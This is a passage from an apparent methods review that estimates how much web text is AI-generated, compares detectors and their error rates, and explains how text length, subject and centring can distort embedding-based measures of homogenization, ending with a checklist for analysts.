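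Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors: Binoculars, Desklib, DivEye and the commercial Pangram 3. They varied the length of the text, its language, the model that wrote it and whether it was embedded in a web page's code. Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of ten words or fewer as AI-written, and its detection rate fell from 100% to 88.6% when the same AI text was embedded in code. DivEye performed worse, and Desklib performed poorly in French, Japanese and Mandarin. The team chose Pangram because it made no errors on texts of more than 50 words.

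That test was small, with 20 AI texts and 20 human ones in each length band. A detector that makes no mistakes in 20 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports a much larger test of Pangram and two rivals, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT and 6,000 that the firm generated with recent models. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the old articles and missed 0.1% to 2% of the AI ones. However, Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked.

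Commercial detectors are expensive. He and Govindan spent about $100 on having Pangram check 1,320 pages and estimated that classifying 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 using Binoculars. Because of the cost, Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues used Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 of their pages through the commercial version, and the two versions agreed on 96% of them. The 96% figure overstates their consistency, because most pages are human-written and two detectors can agree on nearly all of those while disagreeing about many of the rest. Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61 out of a possible 1.

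Detectors can also miss text from newer models. In 2025, He and Govindan built a detection system that recognised almost every site they made with the website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the system recognised none of the 67 new sites they generated. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. When they replaced Binoculars with Pangram, the system caught all 67 Wix sites. A researcher who runs an old detector on new pages could mistake its falling detection rate for a fall in AI writing.

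### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The share of pages that a detector flags is not yet an estimate of the AI share. Two error rates link them: the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and the sensitivity, which is the share of AI texts correctly flagged. If *t* is the true AI share, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the flagged share *p* is

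$$p = t \cdot s + (1-t) \cdot f$$

because the flags come partly from AI pages and partly from human ones. Solving for the true share gives

$$t = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If its sensitivity is 90%, the true share is (10 − 1)/(90 − 1), or about 10%, because the errors nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 pages, the detector misses about 10 AI pages and wrongly flags about 9 human ones. If its sensitivity is 60%, the true share is (10 − 1)/(60 − 1), or about 15%.

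The false-positive rate matters most when AI text is rare. If a detector flags 2% of pages and has a 1% false-positive rate, the true share is about 1%, but a 2% false-positive rate would account for every flagged page. Sensitivity matters more as AI text becomes common. If the detector flags 35% of pages with a 1% false-positive rate, the true share is 38% at 90% sensitivity and 58% at 60% sensitivity.

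Researchers can get a good measure of a detector's false-positive rate by running it on old web pages. Language models wrote very little of the web before 2022, so nearly every flag on a page from that time is a mistake. Bestvater and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022 as AI-written, while the commercial version flagged far fewer.

The same check can reveal problems that don't show up on ordinary test texts. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard English test collection. On web pages from 2019 to 2021, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that site templates were triggering the detector. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from those years, while Open Pangram flagged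 1,593.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody knows for certain which recent web pages are AI-written. Researchers have to test detectors on texts made for the purpose, and the results vary a lot. Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully AI-generated texts in a large English collection and 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with newer models. It caught only 36% of AI-generated texts in other languages.

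Applying the 72% figure to Bestvater and colleagues' estimate raises it from 10% to about 13%. Dolezal and colleagues didn't correct their estimate of 35%. Graphite's error rates for Pangram would lower it to about 34%, but if Pangram catches only 80% of real web pages that mix human and AI writing, the corrected estimate would be about 42%.

### A correction for each kind of page

Using one pair of error rates for the whole web can give badly wrong estimates for parts of it. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 35% of bilingual pages. With the 4.5% false-positive rate for English pages, the formula gives an AI share of 36%. With the correct rate for bilingual pages, 28.5%, it gives 11%.

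Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated error rates and AI shares together, for many kinds of page at once. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, from January 2019 to August 2026, and grouped them by language, length, type of web address and how well other sites link to the page's site. Their Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for every AI share and error rate, then gives more weight to the combinations that would make the observed flags likely. The estimates of false-positive rates rely mainly on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, while collections of known AI texts help estimate the sensitivities. For groups with few pages, the model also uses data from similar groups. Finally, the team weighted each group by its number of pages in the full archive.

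The team also allowed the error rates to shift once after 2021, since both the web and the models had changed. They estimate that 23.6% of pages with enough text were AI-generated or AI-assisted in August 2026, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%.

The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% when the team varied the model's other assumptions, but it rose to 27.7% with error rates fixed at their pre-2022 values. In a smaller trial that let the false-positive rate drift from one snapshot to the next, the estimate ended anywhere between 9% and 22%. Researchers cannot assume that any page from after 2021 was written by a human, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false positives. False positives are unlikely to explain most of the increase, however, because the commercial detector Pangram, which makes far fewer mistakes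 on old pages, also showed the share rising in Bestvater and colleagues' check.

To help separate the two, the team ran a second, independent detector, Binoculars, on every page with English text. On old pages, its mistakes were unrelated to Open Pangram's. But in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, and the team modeled it as little better than chance, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

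Most of the other estimates also rely on Pangram, so a flaw in its detectors would affect nearly all of them. Graphite's results are reassuring because GPTZero and Copyleaks, detectors from other companies, showed a similar trend to Pangram's on the same articles. Bestvater and colleagues also found a rise in em dashes and other habits of AI prose, which is reassuring because these can be counted without a detector.

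### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per host | First half of 2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
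| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in the period, mostly AI | First half of 2025 | 25% |

Some of these figures are easy to reconcile. He and Govindan's 25% should be lower than the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found for the same period, because He and Govindan count a site only if AI text predominates across 15 of its pages, while the 35% includes AI-assisted pages. Checking 15 pages per site instead of one cut the share of AI sites that their method missed in a test set from 15% to 1.5%. Because Binoculars misses text from the newest models, He and Govindan treat their figures as minimums.

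The two estimates that differ most, 10% from Bestvater and colleagues and 33% from Visokay and colleagues, are for English pages from the same archive, only a month apart. They differ mainly because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, while Bestvater and colleagues set no minimum. If pages mixing English with another language are included, Visokay and colleagues' results imply an AI share of about 28% for English pages with enough text. Only 58% of captures have enough text, so if the rest contain no AI writing, the share of all English captures is about 16%. This is close to Bestvater and colleagues' figure of about 13% after correcting for missed AI text.

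Visokay and colleagues made a similar calculation and estimated that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. They write that this range brackets the Pew figure, but the Pew figure is 10%, which is below the range. Different detector settings probably explain the rest of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues fed the detector the whole text of each page, where menus and notices can dilute an AI-written article. They also chose a threshold that produced fewer false flags on old pages, and a stricter threshold usually misses more AI text.

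The corrected Pew figure amounts to about 22% of the English pages that have enough text. The true share for such pages is probably between 20% and 33%, though there is some reason to doubt the top of that range. The overall share includes old pages, so the AI share among newer pages must be higher. If half of the pages published since ChatGPT's release contain AI text, an overall share of 33% would require two-thirds of all English pages with enough text to be that recent, or AI to have rewritten many older ones.

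The estimates also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that mostly AI-written articles made up 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* presents this plateau as a sign that the feared takeover of online writing hasn't happened. Visokay and colleagues instead found that growth sped up. The AI share of the standing web rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

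Graphite measures the AI-written share of newly published articles, while Visokay and colleagues measure the share of what has accumulated online, which can keep rising after the share of new articles levels off. If a web starts with 100 human-written pages, and each year new pages replace 20 randomly chosen ones, with half of the new pages AI-written, the AI share goes from 0% to 10%, 18% and then 24.4%, rising by less each year. Graphite's share was still climbing in 2023 and 2024, which would make the accumulated share grow a little faster later, but not enough to explain why its growth nearly doubled.

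A better explanation is that the two sources cover different kinds of page. Graphite counted only articles and list-style posts with a publication date and the code that marks a page as an article. Professional publishers of such pages had an obvious use for AI and adopted it early. Most of the recent growth in Visokay and colleagues' data comes from poorly linked sites, many belonging to small businesses and local organisations, which may have started using AI later. Bestvater and colleagues' data also show a late acceleration. The share of .com pages with signs of AI writing rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in the first half of 2026.

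Graphite counts an article as AI-written only if most of its text is AI-generated, which could hide growth in light AI editing, but Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of the articles Graphite studied. Ageing detectors could also produce a false plateau, and He and Govindan suspect that they caused a dip in their figures for late 2025. Graphite's detectors did well on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the plateau is probably real for articles, at least up to early 2026, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the web.

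### Where the AI pages are

The share of AI text is highest on commercial sites. Visokay and colleagues estimated that in August 2026 it was 29.5% on .com addresses, 20.4% on .net and 14.6% on .org, but only about 6% on .edu and .gov, which mostly belong to American universities and government bodies. Bestvater and colleagues found lower shares but the same ranking. Differences in language, page length and links explain only a small part of the gap. After adjusting for all three, Visokay and colleagues estimated 26.4% for .com and 7% to 7.5% for .edu and .gov.

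English pages have more AI text than others, at 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. The second figure is much less certain, because the detector catches little AI text in other languages and nobody has measured its error rate in most of them. Changing the model's assumptions moved that figure between 13.3% and 18.4%, but the English figure was always much higher. The estimates of Dolezal and colleagues and Bestvater and colleagues, who studied only English, therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole web.

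AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high when many important sites link to a site. The highest-ranked tier has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and 11.6% of its pages contained AI text. In the lowest-ranked tier, which has nine-tenths of all sites, 27.5% of pages did. The two lowest-ranked tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, have 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

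Many AI-heavy sites are run to make money. He and Govindan used a language model to sort sites by purpose and looked for advertisements and sales links. In their Common Crawl sample, 80% of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 60% of the others. The mostly AI-written sites included many local service businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, while personal and organisational sites seldom relied on AI. One group of 32 near-identical sites carried no advertising but linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings.

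These findings support the idea that making text easier to produce changes what gets published. Among sites in Bing's results that had been active in 2020–2022, the typical AI-heavy site added pages 2.3 times as fast after ChatGPT's release as before, while the typical site that wasn't AI-heavy slowed to 0.7 times its earlier rate. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since owners planning to expand may have been more likely to adopt it.

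### How much AI text people meet

PageRank can be used to roughly estimate how much less AI text readers see than a count of pages implies. The most central tier has 4% of the pages but 30% of the PageRank, while the least central has 38% of the pages and 21% of the PageRank. Weighting each tier's AI share by its PageRank gives an overall share between 16% and 21%, compared with 24% when all pages count equally. The estimate is rough because PageRank assumes that people click links at random, which they don't, and many reach pages through a search engine.

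Graphite found that AI wrote 14% of the articles in Google's search results in 2025, up from 12% in 2024, although it used different detectors in the two years. About half of new articles are mostly AI-written, but the lower share in search results doesn't necessarily mean that Google ranks AI articles lower, because the results also include articles from before ChatGPT. If only 28% of the articles in the results were recent, and half of those were AI-written, the AI share would be 14% even if Google treated AI and human articles equally. A fair test would compare AI and human articles of the same age on similar sites.

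Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, has published newer figures. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* reports that 9% of the pages in Google's top three positions were at least 80% AI text, and about 18% were at least half AI text. Search Engine Journal reports that the ranking data came from about 150,000 pages in the top ten results for 100,000 searches in June 2026. The average AI score rose only from 27.1% in first position to 30.9% in tenth. Those averages imply that many pages had middling scores, whereas Graphite's detectors rarely found a mixture of human and AI writing. The counts of mostly AI pages are therefore safer to use than the averages.

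Ahrefs also checked whether pages were in Google's index. It found 49% of the pages with the least AI text there, compared with 40% of the pages that were at least 80% AI text. The sites could explain this gap more than the writing does, because AI text is most common on sites with few links from other sites, and search engines have long used such links to judge a site's importance.

Bing showed little sign of ranking mostly AI-written sites lower in 2025. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches and classified 13.6% of the sites as mostly AI-written, excluding those they couldn't assess. Within the top 20 results, these sites had a median position of 12, against 11 for the others. This comparison doesn't cover any AI-written sites that Bing may have kept out of the top 20. In 44% of the searches, at least one mostly AI-written site appeared in the top ten.

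People also read AI text indirectly, when a chatbot searches the web and summarises what it finds. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram. Pangram classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated, with the highest share in answers about the environment. The overall share is close to the figures for ordinary search, but someone who reads only the chatbot's answer may never see the source pages and judge them, as someone who opens a search result can.

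## Measuring whether pages say more similar things

Once researchers have sorted pages into AI and human, they can test whether the AI pages are more similar in meaning, and whether pages across the web have become more similar as AI pages spread. The largest study found a clear difference between the two groups. However, the usual measure of similarity also changes with the texts' length and subject, and in November 2026 a researcher withdrew a finding about Reddit because comment length had produced it.

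### Computing the average

If researchers scale every embedding to length 1, the cosine similarity of two texts, written *x<sub>i</sub>* · *x<sub>j</sub>*, is just the sum of the products of their matching entries. The mean pairwise similarity of *n* texts is

$$S = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cdot x_j = \frac{|x_1 + \dots + x_n|^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) uses the second form, which works from the sum of all the embeddings instead of going through the pairs. In the earlier example, the two travel guides and the recipe have scaled embeddings (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their sum is (2.2, 0.8), which has a squared length of 5.48, and (5.48 − 3) / 6 is 0.41, the same answer as before.

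This shortcut makes exact averages quick to compute, even for millions of texts. Dolezal and colleagues instead estimated each month's average from up to 10,000 random pairs of pages. If the similarities of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1 (an assumed value), the choice of pairs alone adds a random error of about 0.001 to each month's estimate, or roughly 2% of the averages they found.

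The formula also implies that, in a large sample, *S* is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. Anything the embeddings have in common raises it, including quirks of the encoder. In Liu and Shu's Reddit data, random pairs of comments have an average similarity of 0.92 with DeBERTa-v3, a general language model not trained to compare sentences. With BGE and mpnet, which were, the averages are 0.52 and 0.11. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similarly large gaps between three encoders that do about equally well in practical use. A similarity of 0.07 therefore means little by itself, and researchers can compare it only with figures from the same encoder.

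### What the average can hide

The mean similarity between pairs of pages could stay almost the same even if the web lost most of its rare subjects. For example, a measure might give two pages a similarity of 1 if they share a subject and 0 if they don't. In a sample of 100 pages where 30 share one subject and each of the other 70 has a subject to itself, the mean is 0.088. If the 100 pages instead cover only ten subjects, with ten pages each, the mean is 0.091, even though the number of subjects has fallen from 71 to ten.

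The Vendi score separates these samples. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers use a similar formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat. It is

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

In the example, each λ is one subject's share of the pages. Ten equal shares of 0.1 give a score of 10, while one share of 0.3 and seventy of 0.01 give a score of 36. Real pages don't fall into neat groups, so the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of all pairwise similarities, divided by *n*. Roughly, they are the shares of the sample along independent directions of meaning. A page that partly overlaps another adds only a fraction of a page to the score. The two travel guides, with a similarity of 0.96, count as 1.10 pages, while one of the guides and the recipe, which have nothing in common, count as 2.

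Effective rank applies the same formula to the singular values of a table, and Friedman and Dieng note that the Vendi score is the effective rank of the similarity table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) reports effective rank and mean pairwise distance (one minus similarity) for code that people submitted to online contests. The submissions became more similar in wording but not in approach. Both the Vendi score and effective rank tend to rise with the number of texts, so researchers should compare samples of the same size.

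Researchers can also measure how far each text lies from the group's average embedding. The average squared distance equals one minus the squared length of the average embedding, so in a large sample it is nearly 1 − *S*. For the group as a whole, it therefore provides almost no information beyond the mean pairwise similarity. But this method also gives each page its own number, so researchers can compare pages of the same length or see which pages have moved closer to the average.

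In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how different the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. With the encoder that Dolezal and colleagues used, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct ranking. Graph entropy, which is based on how evenly each text's distances to all the others are spread, had the highest average correlation, at 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

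That advice may not hold for every encoder, since mean pairwise distance with a larger encoder did reasonably well on two of the three tests. The tests also used single sentences, while web studies use paragraphs or whole pages. A measure that often ranks samples wrongly is more likely to miss a real difference than to create a large false one, so this criticism alone isn't enough to dismiss a difference that a study found.

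### AI pages are more alike, but the pool changes less

Dolezal and colleagues compared pages that their detector labelled AI-generated or AI-assisted with the rest. The average similarity between two pages was 0.0701 among the AI pages and 0.0526 among the others, a 33% difference. Both figures are close to zero because two random web pages usually have little in common.

The effect on the whole pool is smaller, because few pairs consist of two AI pages. The formula from Nguyen and colleagues gives its size. Written for similarity instead of difference, with *p* as the AI share, it is

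$$S = p^2 \, s_{AA} + 2p(1-p) \, s_{AH} + (1-p)^2 \, s_{HH}$$

where A stands for AI pages and H for human ones. At an AI share of 35%, about 46% of pairs are mixed. The study doesn't report how similar mixed pairs are, so the values in this table are assumptions. The changes are relative to a pool with no AI pages.

| Assumed similarity of mixed pairs | Change at 35% AI share | Change at 10% AI share |
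|---|---|---|
| 0.0479, less alike than human pairs | 0% | −1.3% |
| 0.0526, the same as human pairs | +4.1% | +0.3% |
| 0.0614, midway between the two groups | +11.6% | +3.3% |

The midway value is slightly too high. The average similarity of mixed pairs is the dot product of the two groups' average embeddings, so it can't exceed the product of those embeddings' lengths, which is √0.0701 × √0.0526 ≈ 0.0607. At a 35% share, the overall average similarity can therefore rise by at most about 11%, unless human pages have also changed.

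The 35% share applies to new pages. Bestvater and colleagues estimated a 10% share for all English pages online, which would make the rise about 3% at most. A rise is consistent with the correlation of 0.47 that Dolezal and colleagues found between the monthly average and the AI share. But a 4% increase is only 0.002 on the similarity scale, and small changes in what the sample contains could easily cause that.

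### How shorter comments looked like a change in opinion

In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users had not. The study covered 6.06 million comments from 2019 to 2025 in two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users label their own politics. Among right-leaning users in the conservative forum, mean pairwise similarity had been falling, but from December 2022 it was 0.0081 above its earlier trend.

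Liu and Mingyu Shu then tested whether comment length could explain this. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. The commenters and topics stayed the same, but the average similarity measured with the original encoder, DeBERTa, rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the reported effect.

Many encoders can make longer texts look more alike because they compute a list of numbers for each word or part of a word and then average the lists, a step called pooling. Suppose each sentence's averaged list combines a part common to all text, with a squared length of 0.1, and a part of its own, with a squared length of 0.9. Two single sentences from different texts then have a similarity of 0.1. If each text has nine sentences and their own parts are unrelated, averaging shrinks those parts to a squared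 length of 0.1 but leaves the common part unchanged. The two texts then have a similarity of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, although their sentences are no more alike than before.

Gao and colleagues argue that changes of meaning within a text matter more than its length. If all nine sentences make the same point, averaging them removes little. This could matter for AI text even when lengths are equal, because a paragraph that touches on five aspects of a subject will tend to lie closer to the centre than an equally long paragraph about one aspect.

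On Reddit, right-leaning users' comments in the conservative forum shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about that length. Their similarity fell as they got shorter, which looked like growing diversity. It stopped falling when comment length stabilised, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Compared with the earlier downward trend, this looked like a sudden move towards uniformity.

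Liu and Shu ran a placebo test to find out how much of the result comment length alone could produce. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months. In the sample they used for this test, right-leaning users' similarity had shifted by 0.0089 more than left-leaning users'. In the placebo data, the difference averaged 0.0072, or 81% as large. The placebo series for right-leaning users also had a correlation of 0.97 with the real one.

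The replacement comments were still real, and short comments may say different things from long ones. Liu and Shu therefore also built artificial months from a single pool of 8,000 long comments, which they cut to match the lengths observed in each real month. This reproduced 78% of the difference. They also simulated two groups in which nothing happened in December 2022, but one group's comments had become 30% shorter before then. They still found a statistically significant effect in 55% of runs with DeBERTa, 70% with BGE and 10% with mpnet. The mpnet rate is about what the same analysis produces when lengths never change.

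### The same error on Stack Exchange, and the risk elsewhere

The error can also arise when texts get longer. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers posted from January 2018 to March 2024 on eight Stack Exchange sites, which are question-and-answer sites on particular subjects. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, DeBERTa similarity jumped after November 2022 by about 1.6 times its usual variation between months (the standard deviation). This jump could easily be mistaken for evidence that ChatGPT had made technical answers more uniform.

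The placebo rose even more, by 1.9 standard deviations on Super User and 2.1 on Unix & Linux, and almost nothing remained after the researchers removed the placebo's contribution. Answers had grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. The direction of the error also depended on the encoder. Similarity rose with length under DeBERTa, fell with length under mpnet up to about 40 words, and hardly changed under BGE, which had been very sensitive to length on Reddit. Researchers therefore have to measure the error on the texts they are studying, because they can't predict it just from knowing which encoder was used.

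Liu and Shu also looked for other studies that might have the same problem. They found 31 that measured diversity with embeddings and rated ten as having at least a medium risk, including four of the 19 that compared groups and six of the 12 that compared periods. None of the 12 studies whose methods they could verify had adjusted the similarity itself for length. The studies at risk include Patel and colleagues' comparison of 68 models, so some of the convergence they found between newer models could reflect a change in the length of the answers. The ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgement, and a high rating means only that the conditions for the error exist, so each study would need its own test.

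### What was left after the correction

Liu (2026) withdrew the original claim in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, which replaces the first version of the paper and repeats its analyses with a better measure. The new measure uses mpnet embeddings, sorts comments into five bands by length, calculates the average similarity within each band and weights the bands equally. Shorter comments can therefore no longer change the result just by becoming more common.

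On this measure, the shift among right-leaning users in the conservative forum was 0.13 standard deviations (95% interval −0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.96 on the original measure. Liu also tested every other date from April 2019 to October 2025, more than 2,000, as the turning point. The difference between right- and left-leaning users was larger at ChatGPT's release than at only about 60% of these dates, so the release date did not stand out.

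This is good evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. The test of whether the two camps differed could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 standard deviations or more. The results also depend on the starting year. When Liu started the series in 2021 instead of 2019, similarity rose among both groups in the conservative forum, by 0.61 standard deviations on the right and 0.85 on the left. Something may have made that forum more uniform, but the pattern doesn't match the claim that AI affected conservatives more.

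The original result had held across five statistical designs and in daily, weekly and monthly analyses. That agreement meant little, because nearly all of these tests used the same flawed similarity scores. In studies of this kind, confirmation from a second measure of similarity deserves more weight than confirmation from a second analysis of the same scores.

### A correction that reverses a real effect

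All embeddings from an encoder tend to share a common part. Some researchers remove it by subtracting the dataset's average embedding from each text's embedding, which is called centring, and then rescale the result to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which access to AI ideas had made stories more alike.

With the uncorrected embeddings, the original effect appeared under all three encoders. Pairs of stories by writers who could see one AI idea were 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations more similar than pairs of unaided stories. After centring and rescaling, the effect reversed under all three, to between −0.23 and −0.39, so a researcher who used only the corrected figures would have concluded that AI made the stories more varied.

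The reversal happens because AI-assisted stories are more typical, so their embeddings lie closer to the overall average. Subtracting that average leaves them with short embeddings that point in many directions. Rescaling then stretches these to full length, so minor differences count as much as major ones. Two-thirds of the stories came from the AI groups, which also pulled the average towards those groups. The unaided stories were therefore off to one side of the average, and subtracting it left their embeddings pointing in more similar directions.

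As AI pages made up more of the web, the overall average would move towards them, so centring and rescaling could create or hide a trend. Measuring each text's squared distance from its own group's centre, without rescaling, avoids this problem. On the stories, this method gave an effect of 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations in the original direction. The AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer, but when Liu and Shu controlled for length using DeBERTa, an effect of 0.21 standard deviations remained, though it was less certain (p = 0.06).

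### Subjects, news and prolific authors

Similarity rises when more people write about the same thing, even after correcting for length. Liu and Shu chose 30 American political events in advance and studied the weeks around them. In every group, similarity between comments in different discussions rose sharply in the week of an event and the week after, but the rise had disappeared by the sixth week. Similarity between comments in the same discussion did not rise, which suggests that people were talking about the same news without saying more similar things about it.

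The largest jump in similarity in the progressive forum came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. A study that only compares the years before and after ChatGPT would count that week, and the busy election summer of 2024, as part of the AI era. A single measure of how much comments concentrated on one topic accounted for 78% of the weekly variation in similarity in the progressive forum and 44% in the conservative forum.

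Embeddings are especially sensitive to subject because developers train most encoders to match texts on the same subject. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two chatbot answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but human raters scored them only 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Two pages that argue opposite sides of a question can also get a high similarity score. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing, but their measure can't distinguish fewer opinions from fewer subjects.

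A few prolific authors or long threads can also shift the average similarity. Among right-leaning users in the conservative forum, similarity fell by 0.0056 between 2019–20 and 2021–22, even on the length-corrected measure. Less than a third of that fall came from unrelated pairs of comments becoming less alike. The rest came from the forum's growth, which reduced the share of each month's comments that came from a handful of prolific authors and long threads.

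### How far these problems affect the web study

Dolezal and colleagues avoided most of the length problem. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an encoder trained to compare sentences, and excluded texts under 100 words. By default, this encoder also cuts off everything after about the first 200 words, so the texts it compares vary much less in length than Reddit comments do.

Some risk remains because they report no control for length. Visokay and colleagues found AI text more often on longer pages, so the AI texts in this study may well be longer too. Training an encoder to compare sentences doesn't guarantee that length won't affect its similarity scores. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a version of MiniLM, a related encoder, on short questions. It gave "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" a similarity score of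 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when they repeated each question 100 times.

That is a far more extreme change than any in the web study, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 learned from a much wider range of texts. However, its developers cut those texts off at about 100 words, and most texts in the web study are longer than that. Length could therefore have made the 33% difference look larger or smaller than it really is.

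Subject matter is a bigger concern, and the study reports no control for it either. Suppose two pages on the same subject have an average similarity of 0.30 and two pages on different subjects 0.04. If human pages are spread evenly over 20 subjects, 5% of pairs share a subject and the average is 0.053. Now suppose 30% of AI pages cover one of those subjects, such as local services, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19. About 11.6% of pairs then share a subject, and the average is 0.070. These invented values reproduce the whole 33% difference, even though AI pages on a given subject are no more alike than human ones.

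AI pages probably have a different mix of subjects, because they are concentrated on commercial sites. Some of the 33% still likely reflects real similarity in what AI pages say, because experiments show that models and people who use them give more similar answers to the same request. The study can't show how much of the 33% comes from each cause.

News affects the monthly averages more than it affects the comparison between AI and human pages, since both groups respond to the same events. Prolific authors are a minor issue because the study took at most one page per host. A company with many sites could still contribute several pages, but even 32 nearly identical pages in a sample of 3,000 would raise the average similarity by only about 0.0001. The study used one encoder and one measure of semantic diversity, so nobody knows how much the 33% depends on those choices.

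### A checking procedure

These checks would catch most of the errors above. They are ordered from least to most effort, and if an early one fails, the later ones may be unnecessary.

1. Decide which pairs of pages the claim is about. "AI pages on the same subject are more alike" calls for pairs that share a subject. "The web covers less ground" calls for random pairs and a count such as the Vendi score, which responds when rare subjects disappear.

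2. Choose an encoder trained to compare texts, and calculate the average similarity of random pairs. If unrelated pages already score 0.9, the encoder leaves little room for differences in meaning to show. Liu and Shu also recommend checking how much of the average comes from a single direction in the embeddings. With DeBERTa on Reddit, one direction accounted for 99.9% of it.

3. Take a few thousand long pages, cut them to several lengths within the range of the real sample and recalculate the average. If it changes by an amount comparable to the effect under study, length is a serious threat.

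4. Sort the pages into length bands, calculate the similarity within each band and average the results with equal weights. Use the same bands for every group and month.

5. Run the placebo test. Replace each page with a random one of the same length from the whole dataset, repeat this at least 50 times and report the result next to the main one.

6. Do the same for subject and type of site. Label the pages by subject, compare AI and human pages within each subject, and then run a placebo that preserves both length and subject. If the real difference is 0.0175 and this placebo gives 0.012, at most 0.0055 is left for AI pages that say more similar things than other pages of the same length and subject.

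7. Limit how many pages any author, site or network of sites can contribute, and remove near-copies. Report the result with and without them, since a flood of near-copies may be part of what people fear.

8. Repeat the analysis with at least one other encoder and one other measure, on samples of equal size. Avoid centring followed by rescaling. If two measures disagree about the direction of the effect, find out why before reporting either.

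9. For a claim about change over time, move the supposed turning point to many other dates, including some before ChatGPT, and try more than one starting year. In Liu and Shu's simulations with no change in length and no real effect, the standard test still found a significant result in 10% to 15% of runs, two to three times as often as it should. A p-value of 0.02 from such a test is weak evidence, even if the measure is sound.

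## Measuring style, tone and originality

An encoder trained to compare meaning reveals little about voice. A model can edit a page without changing any of its points and still make it sound like all the other pages it has edited. Most of the Americans surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues believe this is happening. Researchers have measured style in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the measure. AI pages score as much more positive in tone than other pages, but the program that scored them was trained on tweets. The best evidence on originality comes from scientific papers, not web pages.

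### Overlap of three-character sequences

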